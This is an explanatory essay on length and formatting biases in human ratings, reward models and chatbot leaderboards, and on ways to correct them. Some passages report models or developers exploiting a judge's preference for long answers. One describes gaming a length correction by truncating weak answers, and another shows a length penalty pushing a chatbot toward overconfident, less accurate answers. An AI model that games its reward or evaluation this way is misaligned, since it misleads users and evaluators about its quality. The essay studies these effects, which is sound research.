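Two years before ChatGPT, people were already somewhat less likely to choose an improved summary if the edit had made it shorter. They may have preferred longer text, or the shortening edits may have been less helpful. The reward model's rate of choosing the improved summary fell much further on the same edits, so it had exaggerated whatever preference for length its training data contained.

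The preference for longer answers depended on what people were asked to judge. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers told labelers to pick the summary that was better for its length, and length then had no significant effect on their choices. Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers had a slight advantage in the WebGPT data, also from 2021, where labelers had no such instruction.

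These labelers had not used ChatGPT, but they weren't ordinary readers either. Stiennon and colleagues gave theirs detailed instructions and regular feedback to keep their judgments close to the researchers' own.

#### Votes on question-and-answer sites

Question-and-answer sites recorded the choices of people who had no such training and were reading human-written answers. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analyzed 23 million votes cast between 2009 and September 2014 on 250 communities of Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. They looked at a dozen features of each answer, including readability, links and the author's reputation. One of the few that mattered much was the answer's share of all the words written in reply to the question. If a question has two answers, one of 300 words and one of 100, the longer answer's share is 75%.

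Burghardt and colleagues think readers were drawn to answers that filled more of the screen. Word share and other simple cues, such as an answer's place on the page, predicted choices better when a question had more answers, as we would expect if people read less carefully when there is more to read. But the researchers did not measure whether the longer answers were more correct or complete. They also did not count lists, headers or bold text, so we can't tell from their results whether layout affected readers' choices.

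Other findings from such sites are mixed. Burghardt and colleagues cite a study of Yahoo! Answers in which length was one of the two best predictors of which answer would be judged best, though the preference for longer answers weakened as the number of answers grew. *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021) reviews several earlier studies, including one in which length was the dominant feature and another that found no correlation between an answer's length and whether it was chosen as best.

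#### Lists and headings on web pages

The best early evidence on layout comes from web design. Nielsen (1997), in *How Users Read on the Web*, describes an experiment that he ran with John Morkes. They wrote five versions of a website with the same basic information and had people perform the same tasks on each. The original version was promotional, with phrases such as "internationally recognized attractions". The others improved on its usability as follows:

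| Version | Improvement in usability |
|---|---|
| About half the words | 58% |
| Same text in a layout that is easy to scan | 47% |
| Neutral instead of promotional language | 27% |
| All three changes | 124% |

The sample text for the easy-to-scan version turned a sentence listing six Nebraska attractions into a bulleted list. Nielsen and Morkes measured how long people took, how many errors they made, what they remembered and how well they understood the site's structure. The layout's benefit was therefore practical, and people didn't need to have seen a chatbot to benefit from it. Nielsen attributes this benefit to how people read online. He reports that 79% of test users always scanned a new page and only 16% read it word by word.

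He advised writers to use highlighted keywords, meaningful subheadings and bulleted lists, which appear in today's chatbot answers as bold text, headers and lists. He also advised them to start with the conclusion and use no more than half the usual number of words. A US government writing guide, *Follow web standards*, similarly warns that people read a smaller share of a page as it gets longer. It recommends at most 110 words for writers who want people to read half of what they write.

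These older tastes explain some of the conventions much better than others. Lists, headers and bold type make text easier to scan, which is a good reason to like them, and the votes and comparisons suggest a modest preference for longer answers. Neither taste explains why a chatbot would answer a simple question at great length. A closing summary goes against Nielsen's advice to put the conclusion at the top, and none of this work suggests that people wanted disclaimers.

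The tastes for length and formatting could also reinforce each other. A long answer may look more complete to a rater comparing two, and headers let the rater skip most of it. Web designers had to worry that readers would leave the page, but a rater has to judge the answers even after only skimming them.

### Why stable Arena votes don't settle the question

In its release of data from April to July 2025, LMArena describes its style coefficients as "fairly stable" over time, though it shows them only in a chart. The length coefficient also barely changed between August 2024 and April 2025.

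If a strong loop had been in its early rounds during this period, the coefficient would probably have risen. In the model, with $a = 0.6$, taste grows by 30% in the first round and 21% in the second. But nobody knows how long a round takes. If people's tastes follow the style of each new generation of models with a delay of a year or two, a few months of votes would show almost no rise.

Raters' tastes could also have shifted before the Arena opened. It launched in 2023, after ChatGPT had become popular, and people who visit a site for comparing chatbots have probably used one before. If their tastes changed in the first months of use and then settled, the Arena's coefficients would have been flat ever since. Votes from people new to chatbots could help test this, but the published coefficients combine all voters.

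The Arena measures length in relative terms, which can also hide a change in what voters prefer. A 300-word answer against a 200-word one counts the same as a 600-word answer against a 400-word one. Suppose voters once preferred 300 words to 200 but found 600 too long, and now prefer 600 to 400. If chatbots' answers had also doubled in length, the coefficient could be the same in both periods even though voters' idea of a suitable length had doubled. A better test would show new voters pairs of answers saved from 2023 and compare their choices with the original votes.

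### The same people two years later

PRISM-X comes closest to a before-and-after study. In September 2025, Kirk and colleagues invited back 530 of the people who had rated chatbots for PRISM in late 2023. Their use of chatbots had grown enormously in between:

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Used language models daily | 5.3% | 32.3% |
| Had never used one | 19.4% | 2.1% |
| Very familiar with them | 25.3% | 49.4% |

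Participants' stated preferences hardly changed. In 2023, each had written a short description of how an AI should behave. When they saw it again, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, and 47% edited it when given the chance, usually only slightly. The researchers sorted the wishes in these texts into 20 groups. Only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42.2% of participants to 49.8%. Wishes for detailed explanations or for a particular writing style, such as concise or formal wording, did not.

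This is weak evidence against a large change in taste. People may agree with their own words to be consistent, and anyone who didn't edit the text counts as wanting the same things as before. PRISM's 2023 ratings had also shown that people's broad priorities were a poor guide to how much they reward length. Someone could keep asking for "clear and helpful" answers while coming to see bullet points as clear and helpful.

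In 2025, participants compared opening answers from four models. The odds that a participant would pick an answer were 1.57 times as high for every extra 100 characters in it. Kirk and colleagues did not estimate this figure for 2023, so we can't tell whether length had become more important to these participants. The researchers did not test the effect of formatting in either year.

The researchers did, however, train one of the four models on everyone's 2023 ratings. Its opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the model it was built from. In 2025, participants chose it 28.5% of the time and the original model 22.0%, but its advantage shrank considerably once the researchers adjusted for length. The preference for longer answers that the model had learned from the 2023 ratings thus still helped it get chosen two years later, though this doesn't show whether participants'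 preference for length had grown.

Researchers could find out with existing data. For the 530 people who took part twice, they could treat each person's highest-rated answer in 2023 as a choice and estimate the weight on length in both years with the same formula. The opening answers were short in both years, because PRISM had told its models to stay under 50 words, and 300 characters is about the same length. Differences between the models would complicate the comparison, but the people and three of the four conversation types were the same.

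The same approach would work poorly for layout, because PRISM's participants rarely had the chance to choose between a formatted answer and a plain one. Findeis and colleagues found that one answer was more structured than the other in 71% of Arena comparisons but only 20% of PRISM's. For bold and italic text, the figures were 60% and 2%.

### Do frequent users judge differently?

If people come to prefer long, formatted answers by seeing them often, frequent chatbot users should like them more than occasional users do. The few comparisons available show little difference between the two groups, and none of them isolates length or formatting.

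Chen and colleagues analyzed the 2023 PRISM ratings and compared people by how familiar they were with language models and how often they used them. The groups did not detectably differ in how well their stated priorities matched their ratings, but the researchers did not report whether frequent users gave length more weight. They also used people's demographics and AI experience to predict which answers they would prefer, letting both change the weight on every feature. This lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points. If experience had made a large difference to how people valued length, the added information should have improved the predictions. But adding so many variables can make predictions worse by fitting chance patterns, and even the most experienced participants had used ChatGPT for only about a year.

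*When AI Gives Advice* (2025) reports more than 1,200 ratings of advice from GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Reddit users. The raters scored the chatbots' advice higher than the Reddit comments, and their prior use of language models had little effect on their scores. The advice differed in content as well as form, so the ratings are only indirect evidence about conventions of formatting and length.

A small result in *Integrating AI in College Education* (2024) points the other way. Students compared chatbot answers to questions about their course, and those who had used ChatGPT for the course leaned toward answers from ChatGe-V2, a chatbot whose instructions reflected earlier student feedback. The others showed no significant preference. The paper reports the ChatGPT users' preference as statistically significant, but its p-value is 0.091, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Students as a whole preferred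 structured answers with bullet points.

Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because people who like chatbots' answers have more reason to use chatbots. In the model's terms, the two groups may have started with different values of $w_0$. Tastes did vary early on. Of the 12 programmers Kabir and colleagues asked about their choices in 2023, six mentioned language style; four of these liked ChatGPT's polite, well-structured answers, and two preferred the casual style of human ones.

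#### Can a few weeks of use change a preference?

Experiments that assign people to different kinds of use avoid this problem. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to an AI every day for 28 days. Some had to discuss personal matters, some had to avoid them, and others could talk about anything. Before and after, they said whom they would prefer to talk to about personal issues. These are the shares who chose AI:

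| Assigned conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

A month of use changed a preference, but only among people who could use the AI for that purpose. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice on five consecutive days. The study similarly found that repeated exposure changed how they interacted with AI in several ways, more than personalization did.

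These results make a loop more plausible because they show that $a$ can be nonzero for some kinds of preference. But someone who has discussed a personal problem with an AI has learned something about how useful it is. Getting used to the look of bullet points is a different process and may have a weaker effect or none. Researchers could test this with the same design by varying the layout of the answers instead of the subject of the conversations.

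### When formatting looks like machine writing

Regular readers of chatbot text may also learn to recognize its layout and come to see it as careless or fake. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that such people are good at detecting AI-generated text. The clues it describes include repetitive headers in articles and essays, and lists in which every bullet has a bold header, a colon and a description.

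Frequent use doesn't always make people better at recognizing AI text. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who often used language models did no better than those who used them less. Participants reported their use in general, though, and using a chatbot for writing may teach people more about its style than using it to look things up.

People also cite formatting when they accuse a text of being machine-written. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) collects the labels people attach to suspected AI writing, many of which refer to Wikipedia's templates and markup. The labels include "overuse of lists", "excessive sectioning", "Bolding of random terms" and "markdown". Wikis have their own markup, so stray markdown may suggest that someone pasted text from elsewhere, and the "markdown" label doesn't necessarily express a dislike of lists.

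Chatbot users complain about layout too. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) describes discussions among software developers about models that answer casual questions in bullet points and add unrequested bold headings. It argues that the dashes many readers now take for a sign of AI come from the same tendency, and that models still use them when told to stop formatting.

What people say about AI writing can differ from what they choose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had tried to improve, and they tended to prefer the model's versions, especially for clarity and excitement. In interviews afterward, five participants expressed generally negative attitudes toward such writing. Most had guessed which text came from a model but weren't very sure. Similarly, raters in *When AI Gives Advice* identified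 GPT-4o's answers as AI-generated more often than GPT-5's, yet scored GPT-4o's slightly higher on almost every quality.

How people react to chatbot formatting probably depends a great deal on where they see it. In a chat window, everyone knows that a machine wrote the answer, so a layout that reveals this doesn't count against it. In an encyclopedia article or a message from a colleague, the same layout may suggest that the supposed author didn't write the text or perhaps even check it. A person could object to bulleted lists on Wikipedia and still vote for them in the Arena, and only the votes would affect a model trained on Arena data.

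If chatbot users themselves were tiring of the form, $a$ would be negative in the model, and taste would move away from the style people see. With $k = 1.5$ and $a = -0.2$, taste would first drop to 0.90 times its original level as people reacted against the exaggerated style. It would then recover slightly as training on their new choices produced a milder style, and settle at 1.2/1.3, or about 0.92 times its original level. The Arena's steady coefficients show no sign of a strong reaction by mid-2025, although a weak one could have gone unnoticed.

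## Can scores and training separate form from content, and should they?

Researchers disagree about whether length and layout are biases to remove from a score or part of what makes an answer good. Statistical corrections can estimate how chatbots would compare if their answers were equally long, but they can't separate padding from words the reader needed. Correcting the training is riskier, because a reward that no longer favors extra words may favor some other shortcut.

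### Bias or value?

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) call length an "undesirable mediator", meaning that a chatbot can influence the verdict through length without giving a better answer. On this view, a win that comes from writing more shouldn't count, and a score should estimate how the chatbot would do against an answer of the same length.

Lambert objects to dismissing the effects of preference training as "just style". He argues that style is tied to the information itself, which is why a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. For example, he attributes the Llama 3 chat models' very high Arena scores to a more entertaining personality. If he is right, the raw win rate is the better score, because people read whole answers and correcting for style removes something they wanted.

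The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Lambert says the Llama 3 models were more succinct than their rivals, so he is not defending long answers as such. He also thinks many developers took "chattiness" much too far, and he welcomes length corrections in automatic benchmarks because they let useful models with shorter answers win. Much of the dispute is about what a score should measure. A raw score shows which chatbot people prefer as it is, while a corrected score estimates which they would prefer if both wrote equally long answers.

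### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the choices GPT-4 Turbo makes as AlpacaEval's judge. For model $m$, baseline $b$ (the model that wrote the reference answers) and prompt $x$, it has the form

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's strength, $\ell$ is the length of its answer, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the length difference. The last term allows for some prompts being harder for the baseline than others. Because $\tanh$ flattens out, a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of two as only 0.96. Each model has its own length coefficient $\phi_m$, whereas the Arena's style control uses one coefficient for all chatbots.

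To get the corrected score, the researchers set the two lengths equal, which removes the length term. They then average the predicted chance of winning across all prompts.

The correction made it much harder to raise the score by writing more. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it beat its own ordinary answers 22.9% of the time. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3% of the time. The correction changed these win rates to 41.9% and 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while several open models that gave long answers fell eight places each. The researchers think developers of open models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

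The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The Arena did not yet correct for style, and its voters also favored longer answers, so the higher correlation does not show that people place no value on length. More likely, the benchmark had rewarded length more than voters did, and the correction brought its rankings closer to theirs.

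Someone could exploit a correction like this by cutting a model's bad answers to a few characters and leaving its best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to short answers and predict a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a weak penalty on $\phi_m$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model's strength before the length of its answers. This reduced the corrected figure to 12.2%.

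### When the extra words were useful

Suppose a chatbot wins 50% of the time on the half of prompts where its answers are as long as the baseline's, and 80% of the time on the other half, where they are twice as long. Its raw win rate is 65%, but the regression, ignoring its difficulty term, would estimate a 50% win rate at equal length.

The corrected score of 50% is fairer if the extra words are padding that impresses the judge, but the correction erases a real advantage if they are recipe steps or exceptions to a legal rule that the shorter answer leaves out. The lengths and verdicts are the same in both cases, so no regression on them can distinguish the two. That requires examining what the extra words add, which the experiment with attorneys tried to do by having a model lengthen the weaker answers.

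A chatbot that writes 30 words when asked for a date and 800 when asked about a contract may be choosing its lengths well. Scoring it as if it had matched a rival's length each time measures a hypothetical chatbot that nobody can use. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing models at equal length is a simplifying assumption.

The correction can also remove too little of the effect of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 test by Yuan and colleagues in which a model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the requested length changed. Some of that range may come from real differences in content rather than from length bias.

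### Correcting the reward

Correcting leaderboard scores for length and formatting doesn't change the chatbots' answers. If a developer corrects the reward used in training, the chatbot writes differently, and any mistake in the correction affects the answers users get.

The simplest remedy is a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token. Park and colleagues added one to DPO, and it shortened answers. But it sometimes lowered quality, according to Lamparth and colleagues, who reviewed 30 published remedies. At one strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's Reddit summaries to the dataset's about 56% of the time without the length penalty and 45% with it. Most other differences were small enough to be due to chance. In 11 of 12 settings with a length penalty, length still explained 19% to 37% of the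 variation in the implied reward for the model's own answers.

Developers can instead change the preference data. Singhal and colleagues balanced their datasets by length before training reward models. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the share of choices the reward model predicted correctly also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%. That is barely better than guessing, so the model had learned little apart from length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed, and the resulting chatbot won only 44% of comparisons with one trained without balancing. On Stack, the chatbot trained with balancing won 57%, so balancing can help when the data contain enough other information about quality.

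Adding data may work better than removing it. RRM (2025) adds examples that pair prompts with answers written for other prompts, so that features that look good whatever the question become less useful for predicting the winner. Training a Gemma model on the resulting rewards raised its length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 33% to 52%, with shorter answers. But the reward model's own score on a set of reasoning tests fell by about four points.

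Another remedy gives the reward model two outputs, or heads. In ODIN (2024), one head learns to track length and the other to score quality independently of it. The developer discards the length head before training the chatbot. A developer could in principle add a head for lists or bold text in the same way. ALBM, a later method from Bu and colleagues (2025), keeps the length head but learns how much weight to give it for each prompt, so length can still count when a question needs a long answer.

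Bu and colleagues tested several of these remedies by having GPT-4o compare each trained model with a baseline model trained on an uncorrected reward. The baseline's answers averaged 261 tokens. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Remedy | Won | Lost | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-balanced data | 25% | 45% | 125 |
| Length head discarded (ODIN) | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| Length head weighted by prompt (ALBM) | 37% | 28% | 228 |

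The remedy that shortened answers least did best. Balancing the data and discarding the length head also more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. This supports making the correction depend on the question. But the evidence for ALBM comes from a single training run by its own developers, and ODIN's developers had reported better results when they compared models at matched answer lengths.

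### Removing a direction inside a reward model

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. Just before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. The researchers recorded these points for wordy and concise versions of correct math solutions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $p$ that mostly reflects wordiness. For any new answer with representation $h$, they subtract the part that lies along $p$:

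$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The reward model then calculates its score from $h'$. This method removes information about length instead of subtracting a penalty, so it can correct a bias in either direction. It reduced the older reward model's bias toward wordy solutions and made newer models less likely to reject a correct solution for being wordy.

The method seems to do little damage elsewhere. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to five points, a generous limit given that only about five points separate the top five models on that leaderboard.

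The corrected reward models also picked the best of 64 answers to each prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. After adjusting for length, picks from four of the five corrected models beat those from the originals, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%, while the fifth model's picks won only 46.2% of the time. On math problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from the older reward model, and the other four barely changed.

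The technique also worked on hedging. After Fein and colleagues removed a direction for expressions of uncertainty, reward models tended to favor a direct answer when they could identify the correct one and a hedged answer when they could not. It worked poorly on the tendency to agree with users, because the reward models also became less likely to agree with users who were right. The researchers didn't test headers, lists or bold text, so it is unclear whether formatting has a direction that is as easy to remove.

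A correction can also look successful because of how researchers measure it. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method from Huang and colleagues (2025) that fits a curve relating reward to length and subtracts it. Across all answers to AlpacaEval prompts, the average strength of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. Training and best-of-n selection compare answers to the same prompt, so the method had not removed the bias that affects them. With one reward model, picking answers by the corrected score lowered accuracy on math problems by 3.6 points.

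### When the reward moves to another feature

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting one bias shifts training toward another. They demonstrated it with Llama 3.2 3B, a small chatbot, and a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. They trained with GRPO for 600 steps, using the reward

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

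They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and repeated each setting four times. They then measured the average length of ordinary answers and the chatbot's accuracy on multiple-choice (MMLU) and open trivia (TriviaQA) questions. The chatbot also stated how likely each of its trivia answers was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
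| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance of more confidence in a right answer than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The stronger penalty shortened answers by 17%, but the chatbot also got 15 percentage points fewer trivia questions right while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. Its stated confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with it. Training without a penalty left these measures almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. It had no clear effect on the chatbot's tendency to change its answer when a user pushed back.

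The researchers' explanation is that reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and hedges add words. When each token carries a penalty, removing a hedge raises the reward both by making the answer sound more confident and by shortening it.

A variant of the earlier worked example shows how this can happen even if the reward for confidence stays the same. Suppose the reward is $q + 0.3\,\ell + 0.2\,c$, where $c$ is how confident an answer sounds and all three features are in standard deviations. Longer answers contain more hedges, so let $\ell$ and $c$ have a correlation of −0.5, with quality independent of both. Picking the best of 16 answers then raises average confidence by

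$$1.77 \times \frac{0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{1.07}} \approx 0.09$$

If the developer removes the length term, the increase becomes

$$1.77 \times \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{1.04}} \approx 0.35$$

The weight on confidence is still 0.2, but its effect is four times as large. The preference for length had favored long, hedged answers and kept confidence low.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can do harm, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty made training favor confidence instead of length. Stated confidence rose by only four points, while accuracy fell by much more. The penalty may have damaged the answers directly, for instance by discouraging useful reasoning. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence during training. Results also varied between runs. With the stronger penalty, the 95% interval for trivia accuracy was 29% to 52%, and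 with the weaker one, the drop could have been due to chance. The study covers one small chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

They also prove, more generally, that no test on a fixed collection of answers can tell a successful correction from one that strengthens another bias or lowers quality, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on which chatbot is trained, because different chatbots produce different answers for the reward to select from. A developer therefore has to use the corrected reward and measure more than the length of the resulting answers. None of the 30 remedies in the review came with all the evidence needed to rule out a shift to another bias.

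### Letting users choose

If people want different things, a developer could avoid choosing one style for everyone. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked chatbots separately for each of 115 Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes. With Elo, which updates ratings after every vote, the personal rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking. With the Bradley-Terry model, the average was 0.04, and the correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of users.

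The researchers conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users, but much of the disagreement could be noise. The data cover 20 chatbots, so with 25 votes each chatbot appears in only two or three of a user's comparisons. If all users had identical tastes and the chatbots' true strengths had a standard deviation of 100 rating points, a ranking from 25 votes would still have a correlation of only about 0.4 with the true one. With 59 votes, roughly the average in the study, the correlation would be about 0.6. The large difference between two methods' results from the same votes is also a warning sign.

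Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' rankings from the topics and writing style of their prompts. For Elo ratings, the error was 35% lower than when they predicted the average ranking for everyone. But they tested the prediction model on the same 18 users they had used to choose its design, so the real improvement may be smaller. They did not measure the style of the answers, so the study doesn't show which users wanted shorter or plainer ones. The PRISM ratings are better evidence that tastes in length differ.

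The easiest way to let people choose an answer's style is to let them ask for it. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested what else changes when a chatbot gets such a request. They instructed three models to have one of 12 qualities, such as being concise, friendly or expert, and compared the answers with ones written without the instruction. An AI judge rated the concise answers more expert than the ordinary ones only 25.6% of the time, and more helpful only 23.2%.

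Asking a model to be both concise and expert did not produce both qualities. When a small Llama 3 model was told only to be concise, the judge rated its answers more concise than ordinary ones in 81% of comparisons and more expert in 28%. When the model was told to be concise and expert, the judge rated its answers more expert in 71% of comparisons but more concise in only 48%, about the same as with no instruction.

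The judge may have taken length as a sign of expertise, since the concise answers were shorter and nobody checked whether they had lost anything important. A later version of the study gave all answers the same length target and still found side effects, so length can't explain them all. For example, asking for expertise could make an answer seem less efficient, because the model added alternatives and unusual cases. Cho and colleagues used AI judges throughout. Users who ask for a short answer may not mind losing signs of expertise.

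### Which remedy for which purpose?

Correcting the score is the safest choice for a leaderboard because it doesn't alter any answers and the operator can revise the correction later. It also gives developers less reason to pad answers for votes. The operator should still publish the raw ranking, since someone choosing a chatbot to use without customizing it will get its usual length and layout along with its other strengths.

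Any correction to a reward model should still allow long answers to questions that require them. A weight that depends on the prompt does this better than a flat penalty or balanced data, although the evidence is thin. Removing a direction from an existing reward model takes little compute, but it made one of the five models worse at picking answers, so developers should test it on each model. Whichever remedy they use, they should compare accuracy and expressed confidence before and after training.

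In a product, users can choose the length and layout, and a system prompt can set the default. The default matters because many people will never change it. Developers should check that a "concise" setting shortens answers without making them wrong, by asking the same factual questions with the setting on and off.
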